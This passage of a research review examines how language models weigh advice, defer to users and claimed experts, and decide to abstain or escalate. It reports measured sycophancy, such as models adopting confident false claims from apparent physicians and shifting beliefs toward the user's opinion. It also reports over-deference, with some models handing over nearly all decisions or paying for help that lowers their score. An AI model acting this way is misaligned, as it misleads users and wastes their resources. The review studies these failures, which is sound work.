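Gemma's decisions depended on both its own confidence and the adviser's accuracy. When its confidence in an answer was 0.85, it usually kept the answer if the adviser was right 50% of the time and usually gave it up if the adviser was right 60% of the time. Raising the adviser's accuracy from 50% to 70% made much less difference at a confidence of 0.6, where Gemma usually gave up its answer anyway, or at 0.99, where it usually kept it. In the earlier table of predictions, this kind of interaction distinguishes the value-of-information account from its rivals.

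However, Gemma was nowhere near indifferent when the two accuracies were equal. At 70% confidence against a 70% adviser, it nearly always switched.

The clearest failure involves the adviser that is right half the time. Somewhat higher thresholds could be defensible for the better advisers, because another model trained on the same data would probably beat its average accuracy on questions that Gemma found easy, but this reasoning doesn't apply to an adviser that the prompt describes as no better than chance. Unstable answers explain only part of the switching, since the study's averages imply that Gemma changed at most about 12% of its answers when the first answer was hidden and the advice was blank.

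Temperature scaling makes Gemma look better here. The researchers used a temperature of 3.3 to correct its overconfident outputs, so a scaled confidence of 0.77 corresponds to about 98% in the unscaled probabilities. By the unscaled probabilities, Gemma gave up near-certain answers half the time in response to advice no more accurate than a coin flip.

### How far confidence moves

The researchers also compared the second-turn probability of the original answer with the Bayesian figure. Gemma 3 12B's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after contrary advice with its answer hidden, and 1.1 times as far after agreeing advice. In the worked example, an update 2.58 times the correct size would take confidence from 0.8 to about 0.37 instead of 0.63, and the model would switch answers when it should keep its original one.

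Other models made similar errors. The original questions were too easy for GPT-4o and o1-preview, so these two models answered a harder version in which the two latitudes differed by about 6%.

| Model | Update after contrary advice (ideal = 1) | Update after agreeing advice (ideal = 1) | Switches after contrary advice, first answer hidden | Switches after contrary advice, first answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
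| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.10 | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | not measurable | not measurable | 81.8% | 36.2% |

OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for o1-preview, so we know when it switched answers but not how confident it was. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters couldn't use the advice at all. On a different task, it changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%). All of these models are now old.

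The ratios are less reliable than the thresholds. When the adviser is right half the time, the ideal update is zero, so the ratio is undefined. Close to that point, even a small update by the model produces a very large ratio. The thresholds avoid this problem and still show the excess.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that this is more than sycophancy, which they think involves overweighting agreement as well as dissent. They suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential, but they didn't compare models with and without that training.

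### The effect of seeing one's own answer

The right-hand columns of the table show a second bias. Gemma 3 12B switched after 85.0% of contrary advice when its first answer was hidden, but after only 39.2% when it could see that answer. When its answer was visible and the adviser's was left blank, the model never switched, and its confidence ended up 21 points too high. Psychologists call this a *choice-supportive bias*, in which people come to think better of an option because they chose it.

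Seeing the answer shouldn't have this effect, because the answer came from the same model looking at the same question and adds no evidence. Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the bias:

- **Copying.** The model might repeat the visible answer without rereading the question. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even and planted the wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed 74.5% of the planted errors but only 8.8% of its real answers, so it was still processing the question.
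- **Preferring text to memory.** A visible answer might outweigh facts stored in the model's weights. The researchers invented cities and listed 400 of their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were visible too. The bias remained, with switch rates of 17.2% when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.
- **Loyalty to its own answer.** When the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size, the bias vanished. The switch rates were 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

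In the last result, Gemma gave weight only to its own repeated answer, which added no new evidence. It should instead have given some weight to the other model's answer, which was a second opinion even if its accuracy was unknown. Gemma's behavior fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own.

In an ordinary conversation, where the first answer stays visible, the two biases work against each other. When Gemma 3 27B's answer was hidden, its confidence after contrary advice was on average 34 points below the Bayesian figure. When the answer was visible, the average gap was less than one point, so a test using only the usual chat format might have suggested that this model weighs advice almost perfectly. For GPT-4o, the effect of seeing its own answer was too weak to offset the other bias, and its confidence stayed 25 points too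 low. The interaction between these biases may explain why users find some models stubborn and others too easily swayed, and why the same model can seem to be both.

A regression fitted to Gemma 3 12B's behaviour on four-option factual questions also closely predicted its confidence and answer switches on school mathematics problems. The regression used the model's initial confidence, the advice and whether the model could see its own answer, with separate weights for contrary and agreeing advice.

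### Why the right direction isn't enough

Most tests of whether models defer sensibly ask whether switching falls as confidence rises and rises as the adviser improves. Gemma passes both, and it is easier to see why this settles so little if we write the Bayesian rule in log-odds and let the weights vary:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} \;-\; b\,\log\frac{q}{1-q} \;-\; d.$$

An ideal agent has $a = b = 1$ and $d = 0$, where $a$ is the weight on its own confidence, $b$ is the weight on the adviser's accuracy, and $d$ is a fixed penalty for being contradicted, regardless of who the adviser is. But as long as $a$ and $b$ are positive, the switch rate will fall with the agent's confidence and rise with the adviser's accuracy. Both effects can therefore be overwhelmingly significant in a regression without showing that $a$ equals $b$ or that $d$ is zero.

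Gemma's thresholds allow a rough estimate of these weights. At the threshold, the left side of the equation is zero. For the adviser who is right half the time, the term with $b$ is also zero, so $d/a$ equals the log-odds of 0.77, or 1.2. Gemma therefore treated contradiction alone as though it came from someone who is right 77% of the time. The other two thresholds then put $b/a$ at 3.0 and 2.3, so Gemma weighted the adviser's stated accuracy two to three times as heavily as its own confidence. Three points can't confirm that the equation has the right form, but they show two separate faults, because $d$ should be zero and $b/a$ should be one.

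The same distinction explains what happens when the first answer is visible. Gemma 3 12B switched less than half as often, but its sensitivity to the adviser's accuracy showed no statistically significant change. A benchmark would have to report both the switch rate and the sensitivity to show this.

Models seem to have trouble turning a comparison of numbers into a decision, even when they can make the comparison. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), seven models compared stated numbers accurately. But when they received the accuracies and the score penalty for help, they picked the higher-scoring action on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials.

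Shapira and colleagues found that newer models respond to an adviser's stated accuracy. Testing whether they respond by the right amount requires thresholds like Gemma's.

### Separating the user's opinion from anyone's opinion

Gemma's adviser was another language model, so there was no person in the conversation to please. A user's disagreement may influence a model beyond any evidence it carries. *BASIL* tries to isolate this extra influence by comparing prompts that give no opinion, a named stranger's opinion, or the same opinion attributed to the user. Any shift that occurs only when the opinion is the user's counts as sycophancy.

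The questions are about uncertain matters: how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether it is acceptable in a given culture. The model states four probabilities for each question. Suppose the question is whether two negotiators will reach a deal, and the evidence is that both are willing to compromise. The model might give a deal a 50% chance before the evidence. It might then say that the evidence has a 60% chance of appearing if there is a deal and 30% if there isn't. Bayes' rule then gives a deal a chance of $0.30/0.45$, or 67%, after the evidence. The gap between this figure and the one the model states is its *Bayesian error*, which can be calculated without knowing the right answer because it measures whether the model's beliefs are consistent with each other.

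The table gives the shifts towards the opinion, in log-odds, when each model stated a single probability. A shift of 0.4 takes a belief from 50% to about 60%, and a shift of 1.16 takes it to about 76%.

| Model | Shift from a stranger's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
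| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The user's opinion influenced every model significantly more than a stranger's did, but the size of the difference varied. The small Llama models barely moved toward a stranger's opinion but moved a long way toward the user's. Most of GPT-4o-mini's movement came from seeing any opinion at all, and whose opinion it was made little difference. A test that used only the user's opinion would have given Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4o-mini fairly similar scores (0.55 and 0.40).

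The user's opinion accounted for little of the models' inconsistency. Before the user gave an opinion, the typical Bayesian error ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the opinion changed it by between −0.03 and +0.06. Sycophancy can reduce the error of a model that has updated too little. It increased the error when a model had already updated too far, but this follows from arithmetic, since raising a belief that is already too high must move it further from the target.

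The larger difficulty is that *BASIL*'s ideal belief ignores the user's opinion. In the negotiation example, if the model moved from 67% to 80% after the user predicted a deal, its error would be 13 points. But if this user's predictions were right 70% of the time, and were based on something other than the evidence already given, the correct belief would be 82%, and the model's 80% would be only 2 points too low. Kumaran and colleagues built the adviser's accuracy into their benchmark, whereas *BASIL* in effect assumes the user is right no more often than chance. *BASIL* reduces this problem by comparing the user with a stranger, who is given a common first name, and counting only the user's extra influence as sycophancy. But users may well know more about their own negotiations than a stranger would.

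The two studies' numbers are also hard to compare because *BASIL* measures belief with stated percentages, while the latitude experiment uses token probabilities. Kumaran later found that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to stand by an answer, which suggests that some of the shifts in *BASIL* may be changes in commitment more than in belief.

### Attempts to correct the updating

*BASIL* tests two kinds of remedy, one of which adjusts the model's probabilities after the model has given them. Where the true outcomes are known, the researchers correct the model's initial beliefs to match them, then carry the correction through to its final beliefs.

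Suppose a model gives an outcome an 80% chance, then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the outcome is true. A consistent update would raise the probability to 89%, so if the model answers 90%, its error is about 1 point. Now suppose that outcomes this model rates at 80% are true only 60% of the time. Correcting only the initial belief lowers the consistent answer to 75% but leaves the model's final answer at 90%, so the error grows to 15 points. Multiplying the odds of the final belief by the same factor that corrected the initial odds lowers the 90% to 77%, and the error shrinks to 2 points. In the experiments, too, correcting only the initial beliefs increased the average error, while correcting both reduced it.

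But this remedy can't reduce sycophancy as *BASIL* measures it. The correction multiplies the odds by the same factor with and without the user's opinion, so the factor cancels in the comparison. The measured shifts therefore barely changed. Llama 3.2 3B's total shift, for example, fell from 0.551 to 0.545.

The other remedy is further training, which the researchers tried on Llama 3.2 1B. For *BayesSFT*, they picked the 600 cases in which the model's final beliefs had been most consistent and trained it to give the same answer whether the prompt included no opinion, a stranger's opinion or the user's. For *BayesDPO*, they showed the model pairs of candidate answers and rewarded the one closer to the Bayesian figure. Both versions reduced Bayesian error, but their effects on the shifts, again measured in log-odds, were more mixed.

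| Version of Llama 3.2 1B | Way of asking | Stranger's opinion | Further shift for the user | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | one answer | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 |
| BayesSFT | one answer | 0.657 | 0.120 | 0.776 |
| BayesDPO | one answer | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.696 |
| Original | five samples | 0.170 | 0.350 | 0.505 |
| BayesSFT | five samples | 0.564 | 0.217 | 0.774 |
| BayesDPO | five samples | 0.178 | 0.161 | 0.344 |

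BayesSFT removed most of the special treatment of the user but made the model far more responsive to strangers. With five samples per question, the total shift rose from 0.505 to 0.774, so a user's opinion moved the trained model further than the original. The trained model is less sycophantic by *BASIL*'s definition, because it yields more evenly to users and strangers, but it would be worse for a user who wanted an independent view. BayesDPO reduced the total shift under both ways of asking and looks like the better method, though the evidence comes from one very small model.

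Neither method teaches a model to weigh advice by how much the adviser knows. The training target is the same whoever gives the advice, so a model that learned it perfectly would ignore a pharmacist as readily as a stranger. Training towards the benchmark in the latitude experiment, where the right answer depends on the adviser's accuracy, would fit the theory better.

### False claims from apparent experts

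Users seldom state their accuracy as a percentage, but they do mention their profession. *PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) put 1,302 multiple-choice exam questions from 13 subjects to 22 models. Each model answered every question twice, in separate conversations. One version was neutral, and the other ended with a confident false claim from someone with suitable credentials, such as an experienced physician for a medical question. The claim came with the question, so the model had no earlier answer of its own in the conversation.

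The main measure is the *follow rate*, the share of questions on which the model gave the claimed wrong answer. It ranged from 3.6% for GPT-5 to 94.0% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed, but GPT-4, released in 2023, followed 80.3% of the claims, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%.

The follow rate overstates the effect of the claim because it includes questions on which the model had already chosen the wrong answer claimed in the neutral version. GPT-5 had done so in 35 of its 47 cases. The table uses the published counts to separate out the answers that changed to match the claim. The last two columns split these by whether the neutral answer was right, leaving out answers that already matched the claim.

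| Model | Follow rate | Answers that moved to the claim | Moved, if the neutral answer was right | Moved, if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 7.4% | 6.3% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 8.1% | 6.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4 | 80.3% | 70.7% | 74.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94.0% | 76.3% | 92.5% | 93.0% |

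Some of the ranking changes. For example, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same follow rate, but the claim moved Sonnet's answers about twice as often. The last two columns are also relevant to uncertainty, because models are usually less sure of their wrong answers. Five of these six models moved to the claim more often when their neutral answer was wrong, while Qwen moved at the same rate either way. GPT-5's 7.6% comes from only 5 of 66 answers, so its gap is less certain than the others.

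Çelebi and colleagues similarly argue that models conform most in the subjects they know least about, but their evidence is weaker. They describe follow rates above 85% in subjects such as international law and global facts as averages over all the models, although the figures match only GPT-4's. On global facts, GPT-4 followed 98% of the claims, GPT-4.1 15% and GPT-5 9%. International law doesn't fit the argument even for GPT-4, which answered 85% of those questions correctly in the neutral version and still followed 94% of the claims.

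In a 2026 conference version, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni added 100 hard science questions from the GPQA test, which the models answered in their own words. Follow rates rose to 14% for GPT-5 and 27% for GPT-4.1, but fell to 63% for GPT-4. The increases are consistent with models deferring more on questions they find difficult. However, the question format also changed, and another language model graded the answers.

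*PARROT* can't show how much the credentials mattered, because it has no version in which a layperson makes the same false claim. Naming an option may account for much of the effect. Every expert in it is also wrong, although a real physician is right about medicine more often than not. GPT-5's near-perfect resistance would be a fault if it extended to physicians who were correcting a mistake.

### Stated accuracy, claimed status and demonstrated knowledge

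Stating the adviser's accuracy as a percentage makes the Bayesian answer easy to calculate, which allowed Kumaran and colleagues to find the thresholds. But people rarely know their own accuracy, so most conversations don't include such a figure. A job title is more natural, although anyone can claim one. A model that discounts an unverified title may be showing good judgement or merely ignoring the adviser, and we can't tell which from the switch rate alone.

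An adviser can also demonstrate knowledge by being right about earlier questions. This is harder to fake and gives the model something to estimate $q$ from. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) builds a system around it. A memory records how reliable each adviser has been on previous questions whose answers are now verified, and uses the record to decide whether a central model should consult anyone. Let $\kappa$ be the model's estimated accuracy alone, $\rho$ its accuracy when it has reliable advice, $\delta$ the accuracy it loses to unreliable advice, and $T$ the estimated reliability of the best adviser available. The expected accuracy with advice is

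$$A(T) = T\rho + (1-T)(\kappa - \delta),$$

and the system consults when this is higher than $\kappa$. This is Kawada and Kellis's condition in different symbols, so a more accurate model again needs a more reliable adviser. As in *System Switch*, though, it is the surrounding software that makes the comparison. The system shows that a track record can guide deference without showing that a language model would use one unprompted.

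Psychologists have studied the equivalent question in people. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) models how participants learn whom to trust over a series of trials. When participants find out the right answers, the simplest version of the model estimates an adviser's accuracy as

$$\theta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ count the adviser's past successes and errors. A refinement gives more weight to advice offered with confidence, so that a confident mistake does more damage than a hesitant one.

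The same design would suit language models. An experimenter could show a model an adviser's last ten answers, eight of them right, and then have the adviser dispute an answer the model gave with 75% confidence. If the model takes the record at face value, it should switch, because the adviser has been right 80% of the time. After two more mistakes, the adviser's record would fall to eight out of twelve, or 67%, and the model should keep its answer. The adviser's title and tone would be the same in both cases, so a model that changed its behaviour would have to be using the record.

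## Does confidence cause a model to abstain or ask for help?

When a user objects, the model receives advice it didn't request and only has to decide what to do with it. An uncertain model can also decline to answer (*abstain*) or consult someone before anyone objects. Consulting is closer to the value-of-information decision, because the model has to estimate how useful an adviser's answer would be before seeing it and weigh that against the drawbacks of asking. It also rules out one rival explanation for deference, since a model that hasn't seen the user's opinion can't be agreeing with it.

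A model that can answer, abstain or ask for help has the same three options as the robot in the off-switch game, which can act at once, switch itself off or wait for the human. Abstaining and asking call for different thresholds. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth $-L$ and abstaining is worth 0. The model should then answer rather than abstain when its probability of being right, $p$, is greater than $L/(1+L)$, which is 75% if an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. This threshold doesn't depend on what anyone else knows.

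The threshold for asking does depend on the adviser. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives it for a junior AI agent that can hand its task to a more reliable senior one. Let $q$ be the senior agent's reliability, $\gamma$ the price of handing over, $L$ the loss from a wrong result and $\kappa$ the price of each of the junior agent's $T-t$ remaining steps. If the junior agent's only alternative is to finish the task alone, it should hand over when its belief that it will succeed is below

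$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\,\kappa}{L}.$$

With $q = 0.9$, $\gamma = 1$ and $L = 10$, the threshold at the last step is 0.8. If finishing alone would take five more steps, each with a penalty of 0.2, their total penalty equals that of handing over, and the threshold rises to 0.9.

Showing that confidence *causes* a model to abstain or ask for help requires changing the confidence itself, which is harder than changing the adviser or the price by editing the prompt.

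### Free abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, tests in four phases whether confidence causes a model to abstain. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 80 billion. All are now dated, and none reasoned at length before answering. They were given 1,000 short factual questions, each with four answer options, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

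In phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the temperature-scaled probability of the chosen option and the model's stated confidence. In phase 2, the models answered the same questions but could also abstain as a fifth option. The *implicit threshold* is the phase 1 confidence at which a model abstains half the time.

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Implicit threshold |
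|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen3 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% |

GPT-4o's threshold is less certain than the others. The published coefficients for a regression on confidence alone put it at 56%.

All four models abstained more in phase 2 when their phase 1 confidence was lower. For GPT-4o, a 10-point rise in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. On a common scale, the effect of GPT-4o's confidence was about ten times as large as that of any of three other possible influences: how hard the question was, how closely Wikipedia text matched it, and features of its wording and topic. But all of these predictors were weak. On a measure of fit from 0 to 1, confidence scored 0.106 alone and 0.139 combined with the others.

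A high threshold can be reasonable. A threshold of 77% would suit someone who thinks a wrong answer does about 3.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. By abstaining, GPT-4o gave up right answers on 34% of the questions and avoided wrong answers on 23%. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

The prompt encouraged this caution by telling the models to be very careful, warning that some questions might have no correct option, and adding that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Every question did have a correct option, so some abstentions may mean that the model thought all four options were wrong, not that it was unsure which one was right. Kumaran later repeated the abstention test without the cautionary sentence, on a partly different set of models. These models abstained less often overall, but still abstained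 more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right. The caution in the prompt seems to raise the confidence models need before they answer, without creating the link between uncertainty and abstention.

A model could also abstain less as its confidence rises without assessing that confidence. Suppose it scores four answers and an abstention option, then picks the highest of the five scores. If the abstention option always gets the same score, the model will abstain only when its best answer scores lower than that, which will happen less often as confidence rises. Similarly, a constant push toward agreeing with the user makes a sycophantic model give way more often when it is unsure.

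The researchers accept that their probability-based results are compatible with this kind of account. They argue that something more is involved because stated confidence improved the predictions in all four models, even after they had accounted for token probabilities. However, Kumaran later found that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer, so the improvement may come from that readiness rather than from a second estimate of accuracy.

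### Steering Gemma towards abstention

Phase 3 intervened inside Gemma 3 27B. *Activation steering* means adding a chosen vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. To make the vector, the researchers used the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining:

$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}.$$

The researchers took 25 questions with a high $m$ and 25 with a low $m$, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. In the high group, confidence averaged 0.64 for the best answer and 0.12 for abstaining. In the low group, it averaged 0.29 for the best answer and 0.27 for abstaining. They averaged Gemma's hidden states at the last prompt token within each group and subtracted one average from the other.

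They then gave Gemma 500 other questions while adding or subtracting this vector at one layer of the network at a time. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it did answer was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering.

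So Gemma's hidden states along this direction affect whether it abstains, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained exactly when $m$ was negative. This means $m$ measures how strongly Gemma favored answering over abstaining, and the vector runs from questions on which it almost abstained to questions on which it was far from abstaining. A vector that represented only an inclination to abstain would have the same effect.

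The researchers built the vector from phase 2. They reasoned that a steering vector should come from the setting in which it will be used, and that confidence guided the choice to abstain only in phase 2, because only that phase offered the choice. They used only correct answers so that the vector wouldn't reflect differences in performance. These precautions are sensible, but they don't separate confidence from an inclination to answer, because the two groups of questions differed in both.

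### What passes through confidence

The researchers also ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of steering's effect on abstention came from changing Gemma's confidence and how much came from changing the rule that turns confidence into a decision. They measured the change in confidence as the change in Gemma's confidence in its best answer minus the change in its confidence in abstaining. They measured the change in the rule by estimating how much more or less likely Gemma became to abstain at a given level of confidence in its best answer. About 67% of the effect came from confidence and 26% from the rule, and the confidence share rose to 71% when they controlled for difficulty. They concluded that steering mainly changes confidence and leaves the decision rule largely as it was.

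But their measure of the confidence route is the change in $m$. Anything that makes Gemma switch from answering to abstaining has to push $m$ below zero, so most effects on the decision would be counted as effects on confidence. In the invented case below, a vector only makes the abstention option more attractive.

| | Best answer | Other three answers together | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
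| After steering | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the best answer loses 0.13 when abstaining gains 0.25. The mediation analysis would record a confidence shift of −0.38, even though the model's confidence in the best answer relative to the other real options hasn't changed. That answer has 53% of the probability among the four real options both before and after. Recalculating confidence over the real options alone would reveal such a case. The researchers did this when they compared phases 1 and 2, but their mediation analysis includes the abstention option.

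Another of their results adds to the doubt. In phase 4, GPT-4o had to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated threshold. Abstention correlated at −0.69 with the confidence measured in phase 1 and at 0.63 with the threshold. When the researchers used confidence measured during phase 4 instead, the correlation was −0.91 with confidence and 0.11 with the threshold. They concluded that confidence measured while the model can abstain already reflects its decision. Yet their mediation analysis uses confidence measured that way.

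Kumaran's follow-up avoids part of this problem. He took a direction associated with stated confidence from Gemma 4 31B's internal state just after it had answered. Steering the model along this direction changed how often it later abstained. The direction can't contain a comparison between answering and abstaining, because the model didn't have that choice when he recorded the state. However, given what his probes found in the same state, the direction may represent readiness to commit rather than an estimate of accuracy. Kumaran claims only that stated confidence and abstention draw on a shared internal state, not that the confidence report causes the abstention.

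Steering a model while varying its adviser's accuracy could distinguish these possibilities. A vector that lowers confidence should make the model more willing to consult an adviser who is right 90% of the time, but not one who is guessing. A vector that merely promotes asking would make the model consult both advisers more often.

### Instructed thresholds

In phase 4, the researchers gave the models an explicit rule for when to answer. The prompt instructed them to silently rate, from 0 to 100, the chance that their answer was right. They were to answer if the rating was above a threshold $T$, and otherwise to choose an option that meant seeking advice from an oracle, a model that has all the correct answers. The researchers varied $T$ from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The models replied with a single number, so they never received the oracle's advice.

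If consulting a perfect adviser carried no penalty, an agent that only wanted right answers would ignore $T$ and ask every time. The instruction makes sense if $T$ reflects a penalty for asking. When a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, asking with a penalty of $c$ is worthwhile if $p < 1 - c$, so a threshold of 80% corresponds to a penalty of 0.2. Because the prompt does this calculation for the model, Phase 4 can show that a model is able to apply a rule about its confidence, but not whether it would work out such a rule itself.

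GPT-4o applied the rule loosely. Its phase 1 confidence and the stated threshold influenced its choices about equally. Among answers in which it had a given confidence, it asked for help half the time when the threshold was

$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6,$$

with both quantities in per cent. For an answer at 80% confidence this gives 46%, when exact obedience would give 80%, so GPT-4o asked far more than it was told to. It also adjusted too little. Raising the threshold from 20% to 50% should have raised the confidence it required by 30 points, but the requirement rose by only 17, from 65% to 82%.

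The multiplier of 1.80 compares with 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. A model that followed the instructed threshold exactly would have a multiplier of 1. The researchers describe DeepSeek as close to ideal, with a crossover of about 76% for an answer at 80% confidence. That figure omits the difficulty term in their fitted equation, which is equivalent to assuming a question that GPT-4o never gets right. For a question of average difficulty, the published coefficients put the crossover at about 96%. With that crossover, DeepSeek would give slightly more than half of its 80%-confident answers even when the prompt told it to ask below 90%.

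With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma chose the oracle less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers therefore had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one under which Gemma always chose the oracle at a threshold of 100%. This selected for following the threshold, but not for sensitivity to confidence. With the new prompt, adding confidence as a predictor alongside the threshold improved the fit for Gemma only from 0.342 to 0.368, compared with 0.105 to 0.241 for GPT-4o.

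### The hidden state before the answer

The researchers also trained probes on Gemma 3 27B's hidden states during phase 1, at the last token before it answered. These probes accounted for 58% of the variation in probability-based confidence and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. Probes at the end of the question, before the answer options, accounted for none. Adding one measure of confidence to the hidden state barely improved predictions of the other, which suggests that both measures partly reflect a richer internal state.

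The same hidden states also predicted whether Gemma would abstain in phase 2, although it could not abstain in phase 1. After the researchers removed everything the two confidence measures could explain, the remaining prediction still had an AUROC of 0.77. This fell only to 0.75 when they also removed what the probabilities of all four options could explain.

This extra information doesn't seem to be hidden knowledge about which answers are wrong. A probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and the part of its signal that the confidence measures didn't share predicted abstention no better than chance (0.51). The researchers leave open what the extra information is, though it could be readiness to commit. If so, measured confidence only partly determines whether Gemma abstains, and the rest has little to do with whether its answer is correct.

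### Handing decisions to a person

In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), eight models predicted an outcome, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, and then either acted on the prediction or passed the decision to a person. The prompt usually included the accuracy of a simple rule for similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. In the paper's theory, the person is always right, consulting them costs $c_\ell$, and a wrong action costs $c_w$. The model should then act only if its chance of being right is above $1 - c_\ell/c_w$, which is 75% if an error costs four times as much as asking.

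Every model handed over fewer decisions as the stated accuracy rose, but the accuracy at which it handed over half of them varied widely. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for the largest Qwen3.5 model and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted threshold was above 100%, meaning that they would hand over most decisions even at perfect accuracy. The prompt gave no costs in this version, so no threshold was wrong in itself. GPT-5-mini's would suit a business where an error costs about twice as much as asking, and GPT-5-nano's would suit one where it costs eleven times as much. Replacing one model with the other could therefore greatly change how many decisions are handed over, even if the instructions stayed the same.

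DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that the penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for asking. The table gives the percentage of decisions that followed the best rule for that ratio.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, minimal reasoning | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Costs stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

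Stating the costs helped Qwen only when it could also reason at length. The longer-reasoning conditions used only 50 scenarios each, rather than 250, so their results are less precise. Training Qwen on worked examples of the calculation raised its score to almost 100%, even on a type of decision it hadn't seen in training. But it had learned to calculate with a stated probability, not to estimate its own, so when the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, it made one up, calculated with that, and its score fell to about 84%.

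This study provides less evidence about whether a model's confidence determines when it asks for help. When the prompt includes the accuracy figure, the model can rely on that and ignore its own uncertainty. When the prompt leaves the figure out, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it asked for help, so that estimate can't be independent evidence that confidence determines asking.

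### Asking an expert at a price

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* measures confidence separately from help-seeking and varies both the expert's accuracy and the points deducted for consulting the expert. Seven open models answered 2,291 exam questions with four options. The researchers first recorded the calibrated probability of each answer without mentioning an expert. They then offered an expert who was right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time, with a fixed deduction of up to 0.2 points and a waiting deduction of up to 1.5. A right answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert. With total deductions of 0.2, for example, a model at 70% confidence should consult the 95% expert, for an expected score of 0.75, but not the 80% expert, for an expected score of 0.6.

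All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident. With no charge for waiting, the rate of asking ranged across models from 38% to 98% on the tenth of questions where each model was least confident, and from 0% to 52% on the tenth where it was most confident.

How often the models asked for help barely depended on the expert's accuracy. When help was free, improving the expert from 60% to 95% accuracy should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. The models asked when they were unsure, almost regardless of whether the expert was more accurate than they were. The value-of-information rule depends on both factors, so an experiment that varied only the difficulty of the questions would have wrongly suggested that the models followed the whole rule.

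Introducing a penalty of 0.1 for waiting should have reduced how often models asked the expert by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four models it increased asking by 12 to 14. At the highest penalty, even a right answer from the expert scored −0.5 at best, while a wrong answer from the model itself scored 0. The models still asked on 21% to 94% of questions. This result doesn't depend on measuring confidence correctly, because asking scored worse than answering at any level of confidence.

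Part of the explanation may be that any mention of waiting draws attention to the expert. Telling the models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, at no charge, increased asking in five of the seven models, by up to 23 points. Not every model fails this way. In a wider test of 46 models at the highest charge, 28 clearly asked more than 5% of the time and 16 more than half the time.

In the latitude experiment, Gemma 3 12B responded strongly to its adviser's stated accuracy once it had the advice. Models may consider reliability when they assess an answer they have been given but neglect it when deciding whether to get one. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and tasks. The seven models also had their reasoning modes off, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results suggest that reasoning would have helped them use the figures.

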